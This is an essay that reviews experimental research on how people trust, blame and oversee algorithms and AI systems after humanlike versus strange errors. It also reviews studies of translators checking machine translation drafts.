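The gap between human and machine varied widely across the studies, though its direction was consistent. It was about 11 points when the researchers presented the crash as a newspaper story, and under 3 points when they repeated that study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The 17-point figure therefore probably overstates the effect in the general public.

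Awad and colleagues worry that the public will demand too little of manufacturers after crashes of this kind. The same could happen with other AI systems whose work a person checks. If an AI proposes a wrong dose and a nurse approves it, investigators may focus on why the nurse missed the error and scrutinize the company that built the system less.

César Hidalgo and colleagues compared how people judge humans and machines across many more situations in their book *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), including accidents, unfair hiring and breaches of privacy. Some participants judged an action by a person, and others judged the same action by a machine. They tended to judge people by their intentions and machines by the outcome, and were harsher on machines in cases of physical harm and on people in cases of unfairness. This is a problem for the idea that overseers go easy on humanlike AI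 errors. People are usually lenient about an understandable slip because the person meant well. If they look only at what a machine's error caused, they should be no more lenient when the error is understandable.

### Experiments that favour the machine

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, report six experiments in which people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. They did so even without knowing how the algorithm worked. The title responds to the claim that people generally distrust algorithms, and the experiments are strong evidence against that broad claim.

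They are much weaker evidence about how people react to errors. Dietvorst and colleagues' own participants had more confidence in the model than in the human forecaster if they had not seen the model perform. People may prefer an algorithm at first but drop it sooner after a failure, which would fit both sets of results. If so, a new AI system would often start with more trust than it deserves and might lose it quickly once someone checks its work.

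*When Algorithms Fail* (2021) more directly challenges the finding that people judge machines more harshly, because it concerns errors that have already happened. It found that consumers responded less negatively to a brand after a harmful mistake if an algorithm had made it than if a person had. The proposed explanation is that people see less of a mind in an algorithm and so hold it less responsible. *Sorry, Siri*, a Texas McCombs article on this research, gives Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of such a failure. Twitter users taught Tay to post racist and sexist comments, and Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours.

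*When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), the American Marketing Association's summary of the same research, reports that consumers are less lenient if the algorithm uses machine learning or if the task is subjective or interactive. Most current AI assistants meet all of these conditions. The effect of machine learning is hard to reconcile with the finding in *Preventing algorithm aversion* that a "learning" label made people use algorithms more. Perhaps people see a system that can learn as more useful but also as more responsible for what it does.

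According to a summary from the American Marketing Association, consumers react less negatively to an algorithm's error if the company says that technology supervises the algorithm. The summary recommends not publicising human supervision, even though human supervision may be what fixes the problem. A company that followed this advice would give the public a misleading idea of which safeguard matters.

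The evidence is unsettled on whether people react more negatively to an error by a person or by a machine. In an experiment with 250 participants, *Why Human Mistakes Hurt More?* by Qin, Zhou and Zhong found stronger negative emotions towards people than towards AI, whether the error was minor or severe. Renier and colleagues found the opposite, but their difference was small (3.21 against 3.04) and became marginal in some analyses that took account of people's attitudes to technology.

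The evidence on blame and use is more consistent. People tend to blame a machine less than a person for the same mistake, but they are also quicker to stop relying on it. A brand's customers are mostly deciding how much to hold a mistake against the company, while someone who uses forecasts is deciding whose forecast to use next. An overseer may have to make both decisions, and could reasonably assign little blame for a mistake but rely on the machine much less afterward.

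### Errors by the unusual option

To test their idea of a bias against the less customary option, Tariq and colleagues changed which option was customary.

In the first study, 594 people read about a college that normally used either human admissions officers or an algorithm. That method had been in place for ten years, 85% of the sector used it, and the admissions system depended on it. Participants then learned about a test in which either the normal method or the alternative had to identify the 30 students out of 100 who had failed to graduate. It missed 16 of them. The second study, with 605 people, used the same design for a company that checks loudspeakers, and the inspector missed 12 of 30 defective speakers.

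Afterwards, participants recommended either humans or algorithms for future use. The table shows the share who recommended whichever had just made the errors.

| Study | Normal method | Recommended the human after human errors | Recommended the algorithm after algorithm errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Human | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithm | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers | Human | 48% | 6% |
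| Loudspeakers | Algorithm | 7% | 31% |

Describing the algorithm as normal in a few sentences of background removed the human advantage in the first study and reversed it in the second.

But participants learned from the background both which method was normal and that the system depended on it, so they may have wanted to keep that method because replacing it sounded risky, whatever they thought of its mistakes. They were also choosing between a method that had just failed a test and one that nobody had tested. Tariq and colleagues did not preregister either study.

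These objections apply less to the ratings of how serious and worrying the mistakes were, which also changed much less. When humans normally handled admissions, participants rated the algorithm's errors at 5.01 out of 6 and the human's at 4.23. When the algorithm was the normal method, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60. The loudspeaker study produced a similar pattern. So familiarity seems to account for a good part of the harsher reaction to machines, but participants still took the same error more seriously when an algorithm made it.

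### Machines that behave like people

A friendly voice or face makes a machine seem more like a person, so it might also protect people's trust in it after an error, if people forgive other people more readily than they forgive machines. In *Almost Human* (2016), Ewart de Visser and colleagues found some support for this, as trust in more humanlike agents broke down less easily than trust in a plain computer.

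Ten years later, de Visser took part in research that suggested the opposite. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *Why a Friendlier Robot Loses Your Trust Faster When It Messes Up* that people can lose trust in a robot faster after an error if it has a sociable manner. The Criminal Law Library Blog's *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes* identifies the underlying study as one by Yigit Topoglu and colleagues in *Science Robotics*, which examined brain activity and hormones as well as opinions and behaviour. According to the blog, people may react to a sociable robot's error more as a social violation than as a technical failure.

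The marketing research matches the later result. According to Texas McCombs, consumers forgive an algorithm's errors more readily "unless the algorithm pretends to be human". People may excuse a machine's errors because it has no mind, and so be less forgiving when it seems to have one. That does not explain why the 2016 agents did better. People may give a humanlike adviser the benefit of the doubt while its advice gradually worsens, but feel that a robot has broken an understanding with them when it has been warm and then lets them down. No experiment has yet compared these two situations directly.

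What a machine does after its error may matter too. The AI vendor OwnYourAI describes two experiments in which people received estimates from either an AI or a human expert. Some estimates were of weight, which has a correct answer, and others of attractiveness, which doesn't. The adviser was accurate at first and then made a large error. It then gave no apology, a simple apology, or an apology that blamed either itself or outside circumstances. The researchers measured changes in people's confidence and in how heavily they relied on the advice.

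Among people, accepting the blame generally works best after a failure of competence, but OwnYourAI notes that this may not carry over to AI, because people have different ideas of how an AI works. One reason to expect a difference is that the cause of an AI's failure may seem more permanent. A person who admits to having judged badly implies that they will take more care next time, whereas an AI that says the same may only confirm that something is wrong with it, unless the user believes it can learn.

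None of these studies shows whether a humanlike manner affects people's reactions to humanlike and strange errors differently. A warm apology might soften the reaction to an ordinary slip but not to an absurd one, and it might even make the absurd error seem more sinister.

### Why the same mistake cannot settle the question

To compare reactions to a person and a machine, researchers need a mistake that participants will believe either could make, such as giving an inaccurate forecast, failing to spot a weak student in admissions, or braking too late. This requirement rules out most strange errors, like the baby food reply, so these experiments provide evidence almost entirely about errors that people might make.

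Even so, participants in several of these experiments judged a machine more harshly than a person for the same humanlike error. So if overseers are lenient towards an AI's humanlike errors, they are probably lenient only compared with how they treat its strange ones, and may still be stricter than they would be with a colleague.

An experiment in which a person and a machine make the same humanlike mistake can't show whether people penalize machines more for strange errors. Suppose people take one point off a person's rating for a wrong forecast and two points off a machine's. They might take two points off the machine for any error, or two for a humanlike error like this one and six for a strange one. An experiment that tests only the wrong forecast would find the same one-point gap either way.

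The experiments also reveal little about errors that overseers miss. In nearly all of them, researchers announced the mistake or showed participants the correct answer, so participants didn't have to find the mistake themselves. To learn whether overseers treat humanlike and strange errors differently, researchers have to keep the machine and its accuracy the same and change which errors it makes.

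## Experiments where equally accurate machines err in different ways

If two machines make the same number of errors but people trust one less, the cause must be which errors each machine made or how easily people could see them. Several research teams have used this reasoning to test whether people penalise strange errors more than humanlike ones. Most found that people do, though the extra penalty was often modest. The evidence that people favour a machine for erring as they do is more mixed.

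### Failing where anyone could succeed

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) asked people to search for targets with help from an automated aid. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets only on easy trials for some participants and only on difficult trials for others. In the second, they varied whether the aid erred only on difficult trials or on both difficult and easy ones, and whether it missed targets or reported ones that weren't there.

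In both experiments, the aid's failures on easy trials made participants trust it less and disagree with it more on difficult trials. In the first experiment this distrust was misplaced, because the aid that failed on easy trials missed no targets on difficult ones. Participants would have done better to overrule it when they could see the target themselves and follow it when they couldn't. Instead they started reporting targets on weaker evidence (a lower criterion, in signal detection terms), and their overall performance got worse. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

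An error on an easy trial is strange because almost nobody would make it, but it is also noticeable. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that failures on easy tasks damage trust more because people notice them more. *Learning From the Slips of Others* links people's trust in automation to their brain activity while they watch it make mistakes, and it also attributes the effect to how much such errors stand out.

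If this rival explanation is right, the result reflects which of the aid's errors participants noticed, rather than how heavily they penalized them. When the aid missed a hard target, the participant may have missed it too and never known the aid was wrong.

Madhavan and colleagues recommend telling operators specifically what an aid is bad at. This should help under either explanation, because operators who are warned that the aid makes errors on easy targets know where to check it and where they can still rely on it.

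### Same accuracy, different errors

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told participants after each practice question whether the aid had been right, so that its errors would not go unnoticed. Their main experiment had 596 participants and three tasks. Some participants judged from a photograph whether someone was over 21. Others predicted whether a criminal defendant would commit a new crime within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to see their date again.

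The researchers made each aid by taking the right answers to a task's 50 questions and changing some of them to wrong ones. The humanlike aid got wrong the questions that people most often got wrong, the anti-humanlike aid got wrong the ones people found easiest, and a third aid made its errors at random. Some aids were as accurate as a majority vote of ordinary people (76% for ages, 60% for reoffending and 64% for dating), and others were right 84% of the time on every task.

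Each participant used one aid. For each question, they gave an answer, saw the aid's advice, and then gave a final answer. For the first 25 questions, they were shown the correct answer afterward. For the next 25 they weren't, but they won or lost 10 cents on each answer. They rated the aid after each half.

The table compares the humanlike and anti-humanlike aids with the random one. "Opposing advice" is advice that contradicted the participant's first answer.

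| Measure | Humanlike aid | Anti-humanlike aid |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (scale from −2 to 2) | No clear difference (+0.07) | −0.33 |
| Estimated accuracy | No clear difference (+1 point) | −5 points |
| Predictability (scale from −2 to 2) | +0.34 | −0.23 |
| Share of opposing advice taken | +12 points | No clear difference (−5 points) |

Participants rated the aid that made strange errors as less useful and less accurate, but they did not clearly rate the humanlike aid higher. They did use the humanlike aid's advice more. They used the anti-humanlike aid's advice 5 points less, a difference that came close to the usual standard of significance, so the result does not show that strange errors had no effect on use.

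If roughly equal numbers of people used each aid, then every type of aid was right about 75% of the time on average. Participants estimated the humanlike aid's accuracy at about 74%, the random one's at 72% and the anti-humanlike one's at 68%. On this measure they were too harsh on strange errors, underestimating the anti-humanlike aid by nearly 8 points, but they weren't lenient on humanlike ones. Telling participants the aid's true score at the halfway point hardly changed their average estimates in the second half.

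Another possible reason for the lower ratings is that people think better of an adviser who agrees with them. The humanlike aid agreed with participants' first answers 74% of the time, the random aid 56% and the anti-humanlike aid 43%. Agreement would also explain the predictability ratings, since the easiest way to predict the humanlike aid is to assume it will give your own answer. In a yes-or-no task, equally accurate aids that differ in how often they share people's errors must also differ in how often they agree with people, so this experiment could not separate the effect of shared errors from the effect of agreement.

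The errors weren't very strange either. People were right only 59% of the time about both reoffending and dating, and few would find it absurd for a machine to misjudge whether a stranger wanted a second date. People might well have lost more trust in an aid that mistook a toddler for an adult.

### Following wrong advice

When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched 43% of the time with the humanlike aid, 31% with the random aid and 26% with the anti-humanlike aid. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also looked at right and wrong advice separately. Their regression gives these approximate rates of switching:

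| Aid | Took right advice | Took wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | 47% | 34% |
| Random | 37% | 21% |
| Anti-humanlike | 36% | 12% |

People who started with the right answer gave it up about a third of the time when the humanlike aid disagreed, but only about an eighth of the time when the anti-humanlike one did. The humanlike aid's wrong advice came on harder questions, and people who are unsure of an answer are easier to talk out of it, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that they trusted the humanlike aid too much.

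If 95 people in 100 judge a photograph correctly, the humanlike aid will be right about it too, so it contradicts only the five who got it wrong, and some of them will see their mistake on a second look. The anti-humanlike aid may be wrong about it and contradict the other 95, who have good reason to keep their answer. If only 20 people in 100 judge a photograph correctly, the humanlike aid may be wrong and contradict those 20, many of whom may have been guessing. The humanlike aid would change more minds on both photographs even if everyone thought equally well of the two aids.

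The analysis allowed for some questions getting more switches than others, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the aids contradicted different people on the same question. Some of the difference probably reflects trust, since the ratings differed too. To find out how much, the researchers would have had to give everyone the same advice on the same questions in the second half of the experiment.

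If an AI errs where its overseers are unsure, they will tend to accept its errors, either because they trust it or because they have little basis for rejecting its advice. Which of these is the cause may matter less to a system designer than the result. Participants seem to have told good advice from bad most successfully with the anti-humanlike aid, for which the gap between the table's two columns is 24 points, compared with 13 for the humanlike aid. One would expect this if the anti-humanlike aid's wrong advice mostly came on questions participants could answer for themselves.

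The anti-humanlike aid also contradicted people far more often, so it changed more answers in total even though it persuaded them at a lower rate. People rated it lower, but participants who used it ended up slightly more accurate than those who used the humanlike one, a difference that was only just significant. People gain most from an adviser that does well on the questions they struggle with, but these participants often rejected such advice, so the aid could have helped them more.

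Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that developers could choose between equally accurate models by how closely their errors resemble people's. A developer who wants users to accept particular pieces of advice might prefer the humanlike model. But if users are there to catch errors, the humanlike model could be the worse choice, since they would accept more of its wrong advice too.

### One failure, easy or hard

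Dreyfuss and Raux came closer to a fair comparison by showing people different errors and then asking everyone about problems from the same small pool. They used 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT (based on GPT-3.5) answered 82% of them correctly and did about as well on problems that people find hard as on those they find easy.

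Before showing any results, the researchers asked 222 people to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen person had solved each of ten problems, and 911 people to estimate the same for ChatGPT. For every 10-point increase in human difficulty, estimates fell about 6.5 points for people and 3.2 for ChatGPT. Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest.

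The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, which is close to the truth, but people misjudged where it was likely to fail. An overseer with these expectations would check the hard sums and skip the easy ones, although ChatGPT failed about as often on both. Participants also gave ChatGPT a 100% chance of success in 43% of their estimates, compared with 14% when they were judging people.

The gentler slope for ChatGPT might mean that people only partly apply human difficulty to AI, but some of it may instead be because people think machines are better at maths. Among the tenth of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants who were most optimistic about other people, estimates for other people fell with difficulty at nearly the same rate as the estimates for ChatGPT.

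The next stage tested penalties for failure by having participants estimate the chance of success on one hard problem, see a success or failure on a different problem, and then estimate again. In the paper's regression, a ChatGPT failure on a typical easy problem lowered expectations by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a typical hard one. The difference is a modest penalty for strangeness, because ChatGPT's easy failures didn't predict worse performance than its hard ones.

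When a person had failed, the equivalent difference was about 11 points. The sample was too small to be sure that the two differ, but there is no sign that people judge a machine's easy failures more harshly than a person's. They seem to apply a weaker version of the rule they use for each other. The 5-point difference for machines may be an underestimate, because participants always predicted performance on a hard problem and may have thought a failure on an easy one was less relevant.

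Anthis and colleagues ran a similar test with money at stake and got a weaker result. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. If a randomly drawn price was no higher than their bid, they paid that price, so it made sense to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

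The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid only about a cent less than those who had seen errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

That doesn't rule out a penalty. The estimate is imprecise enough that failing on easy diagrams might cost the tool about three cents, as much as making two more errors. Anthis and colleagues designed the experiment to detect effects of about five cents, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. They did find a small difference when they asked people how much they expected AI to help them in general. They also describe earlier work by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which people thought a model was less accurate when it failed on tasks labelled "easy" than when it failed on those labelled "difficult" or "impossible".

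The design may also have made strange errors less alarming. Participants saw a summary of the tool's results, including its error rate, before they bid, so they didn't have to infer its reliability from a few memorable failures. The researchers arranged the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, which made the pattern of errors easy to spot. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may mind strange errors less when they can learn where to expect them. For instance, people rely on calculators without hesitation, even though calculators' abilities are very unhumanlike.

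Experience with AI may matter too. In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues found signs that errors on easy diagrams did put off people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. This fits the human projection model, which predicts that people who know a system better will rely less on how hard a task is for humans when they judge it. Dreyfuss and Raux collected their maths estimates in late 2023, when ChatGPT was about a year old, so people with several more years of experience might react less strongly.

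ChatGPT's error pattern in the maths experiment is dated, and Dreyfuss and Raux caution against using it to describe newer models. If a model's failures more closely match what people find difficult, the same expectations will be more accurate, and a larger penalty for failing easy tasks will be partly justified.

### Two kinds of useless answer

All the experiments described so far classify errors by which items the machine gets wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux's parenting experiment is the main one to classify them by what wrong answer the machine gives, and it found the clearest penalty for strange errors.

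The researchers used Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, so its typical mistake is to give a good answer to a different question. From real conversations, the researchers chose five pairs of failures. In each pair, two users had asked the same thing in different words. Parents had rated both replies about equally useless but found one misunderstanding much more reasonable than the other. The car seat and baby food replies came from this set.

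The main experiment had 905 participants, who all had children under 18, were expecting a child or were trying to conceive. Everyone saw the same three useful answers, followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were the more reasonable failures for 451 people and the less reasonable ones for 454. After each answer, participants estimated how often the chatbot was right and said how much they trusted it.

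Both kinds of failure lowered participants' estimates of accuracy and their trust, but the drop after unreasonable failures was 80% larger for estimated accuracy and 75% larger for trust. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable failures, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones.

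The researchers also checked how many people used Dewey in the following three weeks. The shares were 3.3% and 1.3%, or about 15 people and 6. This supports the other results, but it is weaker evidence than the choice of link, because with so few users a handful of different decisions could have removed the difference.

Because the replies were equally useless, participants can't have reacted simply to getting less help. But some may not have noticed that the reasonable failures were failures. A reply about where to install a car seat looks quite like an answer to a question about which one to buy. When the researchers asked other parents to rate the usefulness of the replies, they warned them that some might "appear useful at a glance" but not be useful. In the main experiment, they highlighted the last two questions in a different colour to attract attention. But participants rated only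 the chatbot, not the individual replies, so the ratings don't show who had spotted the problem.

The whole difference in ratings could in principle arise because some people didn't notice the reasonable failures. The average drop would be 80% larger for the unreasonable failures, as the researchers found, if everyone noticed those, only 56% noticed the reasonable ones, and everyone who noticed a failure lowered their rating by the same amount. It seems unlikely that 44% of such attentive parents missed the reasonable failures, but even if fewer did, people forgave those failures less than the average ratings suggest.

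Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the extra penalty on Dewey was unfair, because Dewey always returns the stored answer that is closest by its own measure of similarity, and an answer that seems absurd to a person may be a near miss on that measure. Most of Dewey's answers were useful, so people who gave up on it after two strange failures lost a good source of advice.

Still, a chatbot's strange failures may be informative even if its overall accuracy is high. A chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food might match questions more crudely than one that confuses two questions about car seats, so it might also do worse on other questions. Participants who had never used Dewey couldn't know which kind of chatbot it was. To tell whether their reaction is generally a mistake, researchers would need to check across many chatbots whether those with stranger failures are less accurate overall.

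### What one answer suggests about other tasks

A strange error does more damage if people also hold it against the system on unrelated tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux report that, in work by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, people inferred from a model's performance in maths how it would do in physics, but not how it would do in literature. They think this is because people see ability in maths as more closely related to ability in physics than to literature. If so, a strange arithmetic error should make people trust an AI much less as a physics tutor, but only a little less as a literary critic.

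Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found that beliefs about an AI carry over more widely, from one kind of task to another. They asked 240 people to use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. Its accuracy differed between tasks, but a final estimate of its accuracy that was 10 points higher on one task went with a first estimate that was 3 to 4 points higher on the next. Some of this link may exist because some people are more trusting of any machine, as the researchers found when they compared participants' first estimates.

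Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as Bayes' rule would require. This counts against the idea that people always overreact when they see a machine fail. But Biswas and colleagues didn't vary how strange the errors were, so a single absurd answer might still change people's estimates much more than the ordinary mistakes in their experiment did.

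People can also generalise from impressive successes and overlook strange failures. In Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment, participants assigned 60 maths problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy half and 23% of the hard half, while the AI solved 66% of each. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each type.

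The best choice was to give the AI only the hard problems, which would produce about 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving it every problem would produce 13.2, and giving it none would produce about 10.1.

The researchers presented the AI to 59 participants as "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and appeared to type its answers, and to the other 58 as a "black box", described in impersonal terms. In the Morgan group, 34% of participants gave the AI everything, compared with 15% in the black box group. Only 55% of the Morgan group made the best choice, compared with 73% of the black box group.

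The two groups saw an AI with the same abilities, so this experiment doesn't directly test how people react to different kinds of error. It does show that a strange pattern of errors doesn't always put people off. Those who gave Morgan everything had the chance to see it fail a third of the easy problems, and they still chose it over people who were better at them. The model of human projection predicts this all-or-nothing choice.

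The groups were small, and 34% and 15% were about 20 and 9 people. The impersonal description also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, although the difference remained when Dreyfuss and Raux accounted for them. An earlier sample of 309 people also gave the AI everything less often when it was a black box, but they were no more likely to choose correctly. This may be because the researchers hadn't yet labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school", and many participants misjudged which were hard. Removing a system's humanlike features may make people more cautious without showing them where it fails.

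### Users who can walk away

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public doing short online studies for small sums. They risked 10 cents on a prediction about a defendant, or bid less than 50 cents for help with a diagram. Judges and radiologists make decisions that matter to other people, and they know more about which cases are hard. That knowledge might help them recognise a strange error as a fault in the system, or it might make the error seem even more damning. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with the professionals who use such tools.

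Participants also had different options from those of an overseer. A parent who loses faith in Dewey can read an article instead, but then misses Dewey's good advice. A nurse who checks AI-drafted messages to patients usually has to check the next one too, whatever she thinks of the system. If a strange error makes her read that message more carefully, she may catch a mistake she would otherwise have missed. Losing trust could therefore make her a better overseer, at least until the extra checking takes time she needs for other patients.

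Overseers who rate answers for training usually judge the answer, not the system that produced it. Dreyfuss and Raux's ratings suggest that people can judge an answer's usefulness separately from its strangeness. The two replies in each pair had the same low median usefulness score, even though parents typically found one misunderstanding much more reasonable than the other. A paid rater with clear instructions might likewise give a humanlike error and an equally harmful strange one the same score, even if the strange one would discourage that rater from using the system at home.

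## Translators checking machine translations

Many translation companies have a machine draft a translation and pay a person to correct it, a job translators call post-editing. Because the original text determines what the translation should mean, researchers can list the errors in a draft and check which ones the person changed, without having to ask what the person thinks of the machine. People have done this job through several generations of technology, as the machines' errors came to look more like human ones.

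Until 2016, Google Translate was a statistical system. It pieced sentences together from phrases in earlier translations, and it often left words untranslated or garbled the grammar. The neural system that replaced it writes much smoother sentences. Castilho et al. (2017) had professional translators compare the two kinds of system in four language pairs. The translators found the neural drafts more fluent and marked fewer errors in them overall, but the results were mixed for omissions, additions and mistranslations. Human translators make these errors too, and someone who reads only the translation may see no sign of them.

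An editor may notice a wrong word but leave it, or replace it with another wrong word, so the share of errors that editors correct is only a rough estimate of the share they notice.

### Two generations of Google Translate

*The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) compared two groups of students who corrected machine translations of the same 486-word Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs from English into Japanese. In 2014, 43 students corrected Google's statistical translation. In 2017, 28 students with similar English skills corrected Google's neural translation. Both groups were taking a practical translation course, but translation was not their main subject.

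The neural draft was much better than the statistical one, with 10 major errors compared with 31. The students corrected only 68% of the major errors in the neural draft, compared with 77.7% in the statistical draft, but the neural version still ended up better, with an average of 3.2 major errors left compared with 6.9.

Yamada also had the 2017 students translate without a machine draft, to see what errors they made. The most common was distorting the meaning, at 42% of the total. The neural draft had a similar mix of errors, while the statistical draft had more untranslated words and faulty syntax, which people spot easily. Yamada concludes that students correct neural translations less well because they share the system's weaknesses.

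The experiment can't confirm this, because the neural system may have removed the easier errors. Suppose the statistical draft contained 21 errors that students corrected 82% of the time and ten that they corrected 68% of the time. Their overall rate would be about 78%. If the neural system then fixed the 21 easier errors, the rate would fall to 68%, even though the students had become no worse at correcting errors. The same two sentences gave students the most trouble in both years, which lends this explanation some support.

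In one of the two sentences, Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, "turned to NeXT Computer" when Apple's own operating system failed. In the neural draft he "moved to" NeXT, as if he had changed jobs, and most students overlooked the error. That sentence accounted for 38% of the errors that students failed to correct in 2017. In the other sentence, Jobs "was credited" as an executive producer of *Toy Story*, which the neural system translated as "became a member". Students edited this sentence more than average, but some merely changed it to say that he had invested money. Yamada attributes both failures to weak English, not to anything special about checking a machine's work.

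Chance could also explain the lower correction rate. In the conclusion, Yamada reports no significant difference between the two rates, and with one text and only ten major errors, a single hard sentence could change a rate considerably. The rarity of errors in the neural draft could also have lowered its rate, because people tend to miss a larger share of rare things.

### One model, two styles

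In *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) avoided several of these problems by using one model, one source text and one class of students. They had GPT-5 translate a 594-word British newspaper editorial about the future of the European Union into French twice, once asking only for a translation and once asking for varied, natural French that didn't copy English structures. They then randomly assigned each version to six of 12 master's students in translation, all native French speakers, who had 110 minutes to correct it.

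Two experienced translators found 31 errors in the more literal version and 24 in the more idiomatic one. Students missed 49.2% of the errors in the literal version and 70.8% of those in the idiomatic version.

One error was a missing word. The editorial describes a war "that has horrified European populations". The literal version has "les populations européennes", but the idiomatic one has "les opinions publiques", meaning public opinion in various countries, and drops "European". Three of the six students who had the idiomatic version didn't put the word back. The French sentence sounds natural without it, and "européenne" appears a few words earlier, so a reader is unlikely to sense that anything is missing. To find the omission, a student has to compare the sentence with the English almost word by word.

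Scourneau and De Faria Pires think the smoother phrase may have made the omission less noticeable, which fits the theory that fluent writing lowers suspicion. But the literal version doesn't contain this omission, so nobody knows how many students would have missed it there. The whole comparison has the same problem, because the two versions contain different errors, and those in the idiomatic version may have been harder to find regardless of the surrounding style.

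The groups were also very small. One student with the literal version missed about 77% of the errors, a higher share than four of the six students with the idiomatic version missed. The students with the idiomatic version may have happened to be less careful, or may have become less vigilant because they had less to do. Having every student correct both versions wouldn't have solved this, because they would already have known the text when they corrected the second version.

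### The share missed and the number left

The idiomatic version looks like the worse starting draft when judged by the missed errors, but not when judged by the finished texts. The table averages the two translators' assessments.

| Per student | Literal version | Idiomatic version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
| Errors left untouched | 15.3 | 17.0 |
| Failed corrections and new errors | 12.0 | 5.3 |
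| Total problems in the final text | 27.3 | 22.3 |

Students with the idiomatic version left slightly more errors untouched, even though their draft had fewer to begin with. But they also made fewer harmful changes, and their final texts had about five fewer problems. Those texts weren't necessarily better, because the two translators thought some errors in the idiomatic draft were more serious.

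Students with the literal version made about 36 changes each, compared with 21 for the others. They corrected more errors but also spoiled more good sentences. In signal detection terms, part of the difference in missed errors may come from a lower threshold for changing the text rather than a better ability to tell errors from correct translations.

Yamada's students also missed a larger share of the errors in the better, neural draft, but the number they left fell by more than half because the draft had fewer errors to begin with. They left 32% of its ten major errors uncorrected, and would have had to leave more than 69% to end up with a worse text than in 2014.

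Even weak editors can benefit from a good draft. *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I* (Lesznyák, 2026) found that beginners who corrected a machine's draft averaged 22.17 errors, while those who translated from scratch averaged 27.09. Most of the difference was in accuracy errors.

A client who wants a good translation cares mainly about the number of errors left. But the share of errors the editor misses matters to anyone who relies on the editor as a safeguard. If an editor misses 70% of errors, three or four will remain in a draft with five, which may be tolerable. If the system does badly on an unfamiliar subject and makes 50, the editor will leave 35. Studies need to report both figures, because either one alone can make a change of system look better or worse than it is.

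### Professional translators

Professionals also miss many errors, at least under test conditions. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors in neural translations from English into Italian and Dutch. The six professionals who worked without help corrected 44% of them. Those who saw highlights on suspect words corrected 60–63%, although most said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Professionals may correct more in ordinary commercial work. Yamada cites a 2017 study by Comparin and Mendes in which editors correctly revised 85% of the errors in translations into Italian, though a relatively high number of accuracy errors remained.

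It is less clear whether professionals miss more errors as drafts improve. Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, had 15 professionals correct English-to-Czech drafts from 13 neural systems, and 17 others review the results. The severity of the errors left after editing had no significant relationship with a system's score on a standard automatic measure of quality. If the better systems made fewer errors, this could mean that editors corrected a smaller share of those systems' errors. But most of the systems had similar scores, and differences between editors could easily have hidden a small effect. Editing seems to have helped a great deal. For one of the best systems, reviewers gave the raw drafts an average severity of 0.83 per sentence and the edited ones 0.28.

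*Differences between SMT and NMT Output* (Mutal, Volkart and colleagues, 2019) seems to support Yamada's explanation. Three professional translators at Swiss Post looked at 143 places where a statistical draft differed from the official translation and 143 where a neural draft did. A majority would have changed 69% of the statistical system's wordings but only 15% of the neural system's. They also agreed with each other less about the neural wordings, scoring 0.17 compared with 0.33 for the statistical ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mutal and colleagues suggest that errors are easier to identify in statistical output. But most of the neural differences were acceptable paraphrases, so the translators may have been disagreeing about taste.

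In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), ten specialised translators corrected documents that mixed machine translations with professional human ones, believing that all of the text came from a machine. They edited the human translations almost as much as the machine ones. They also reported wrong terminology, omissions and typing errors in similar proportions of both, with no significant difference in any language pair. Translators who overlook humanlike errors might report fewer problems in human translations, and these translators did not. But the comparison leaves out the errors they missed, so it can't rule out a difference in detection.

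Knowing the subject can matter more than language skill when checking a machine translation. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had people correct French machine translations of research abstracts about language technology. Sixteen were experts in the field, often working on their own abstracts, and four were translators, linguists or translation students. In the texts that both groups corrected, the experts left about 19% of the machine's errors untouched, and the language specialists left about 37%. How plausible an error looks depends partly on who checks it, since a wrong technical term can look right to a translator even when the researcher who wrote the paper would easily spot it.

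The translation system DeepL produced the highest-scoring drafts in that study, but after editing, those from its competitor Systran scored higher, at 89.7 out of 100 compared with 84.5 for DeepL's. Only about a tenth of Systran's errors concerned meaning, compared with a quarter of DeepL's. Editors may have found Systran's awkward wording easier to fix than DeepL's distortions of meaning, though the sample was too small to be sure.

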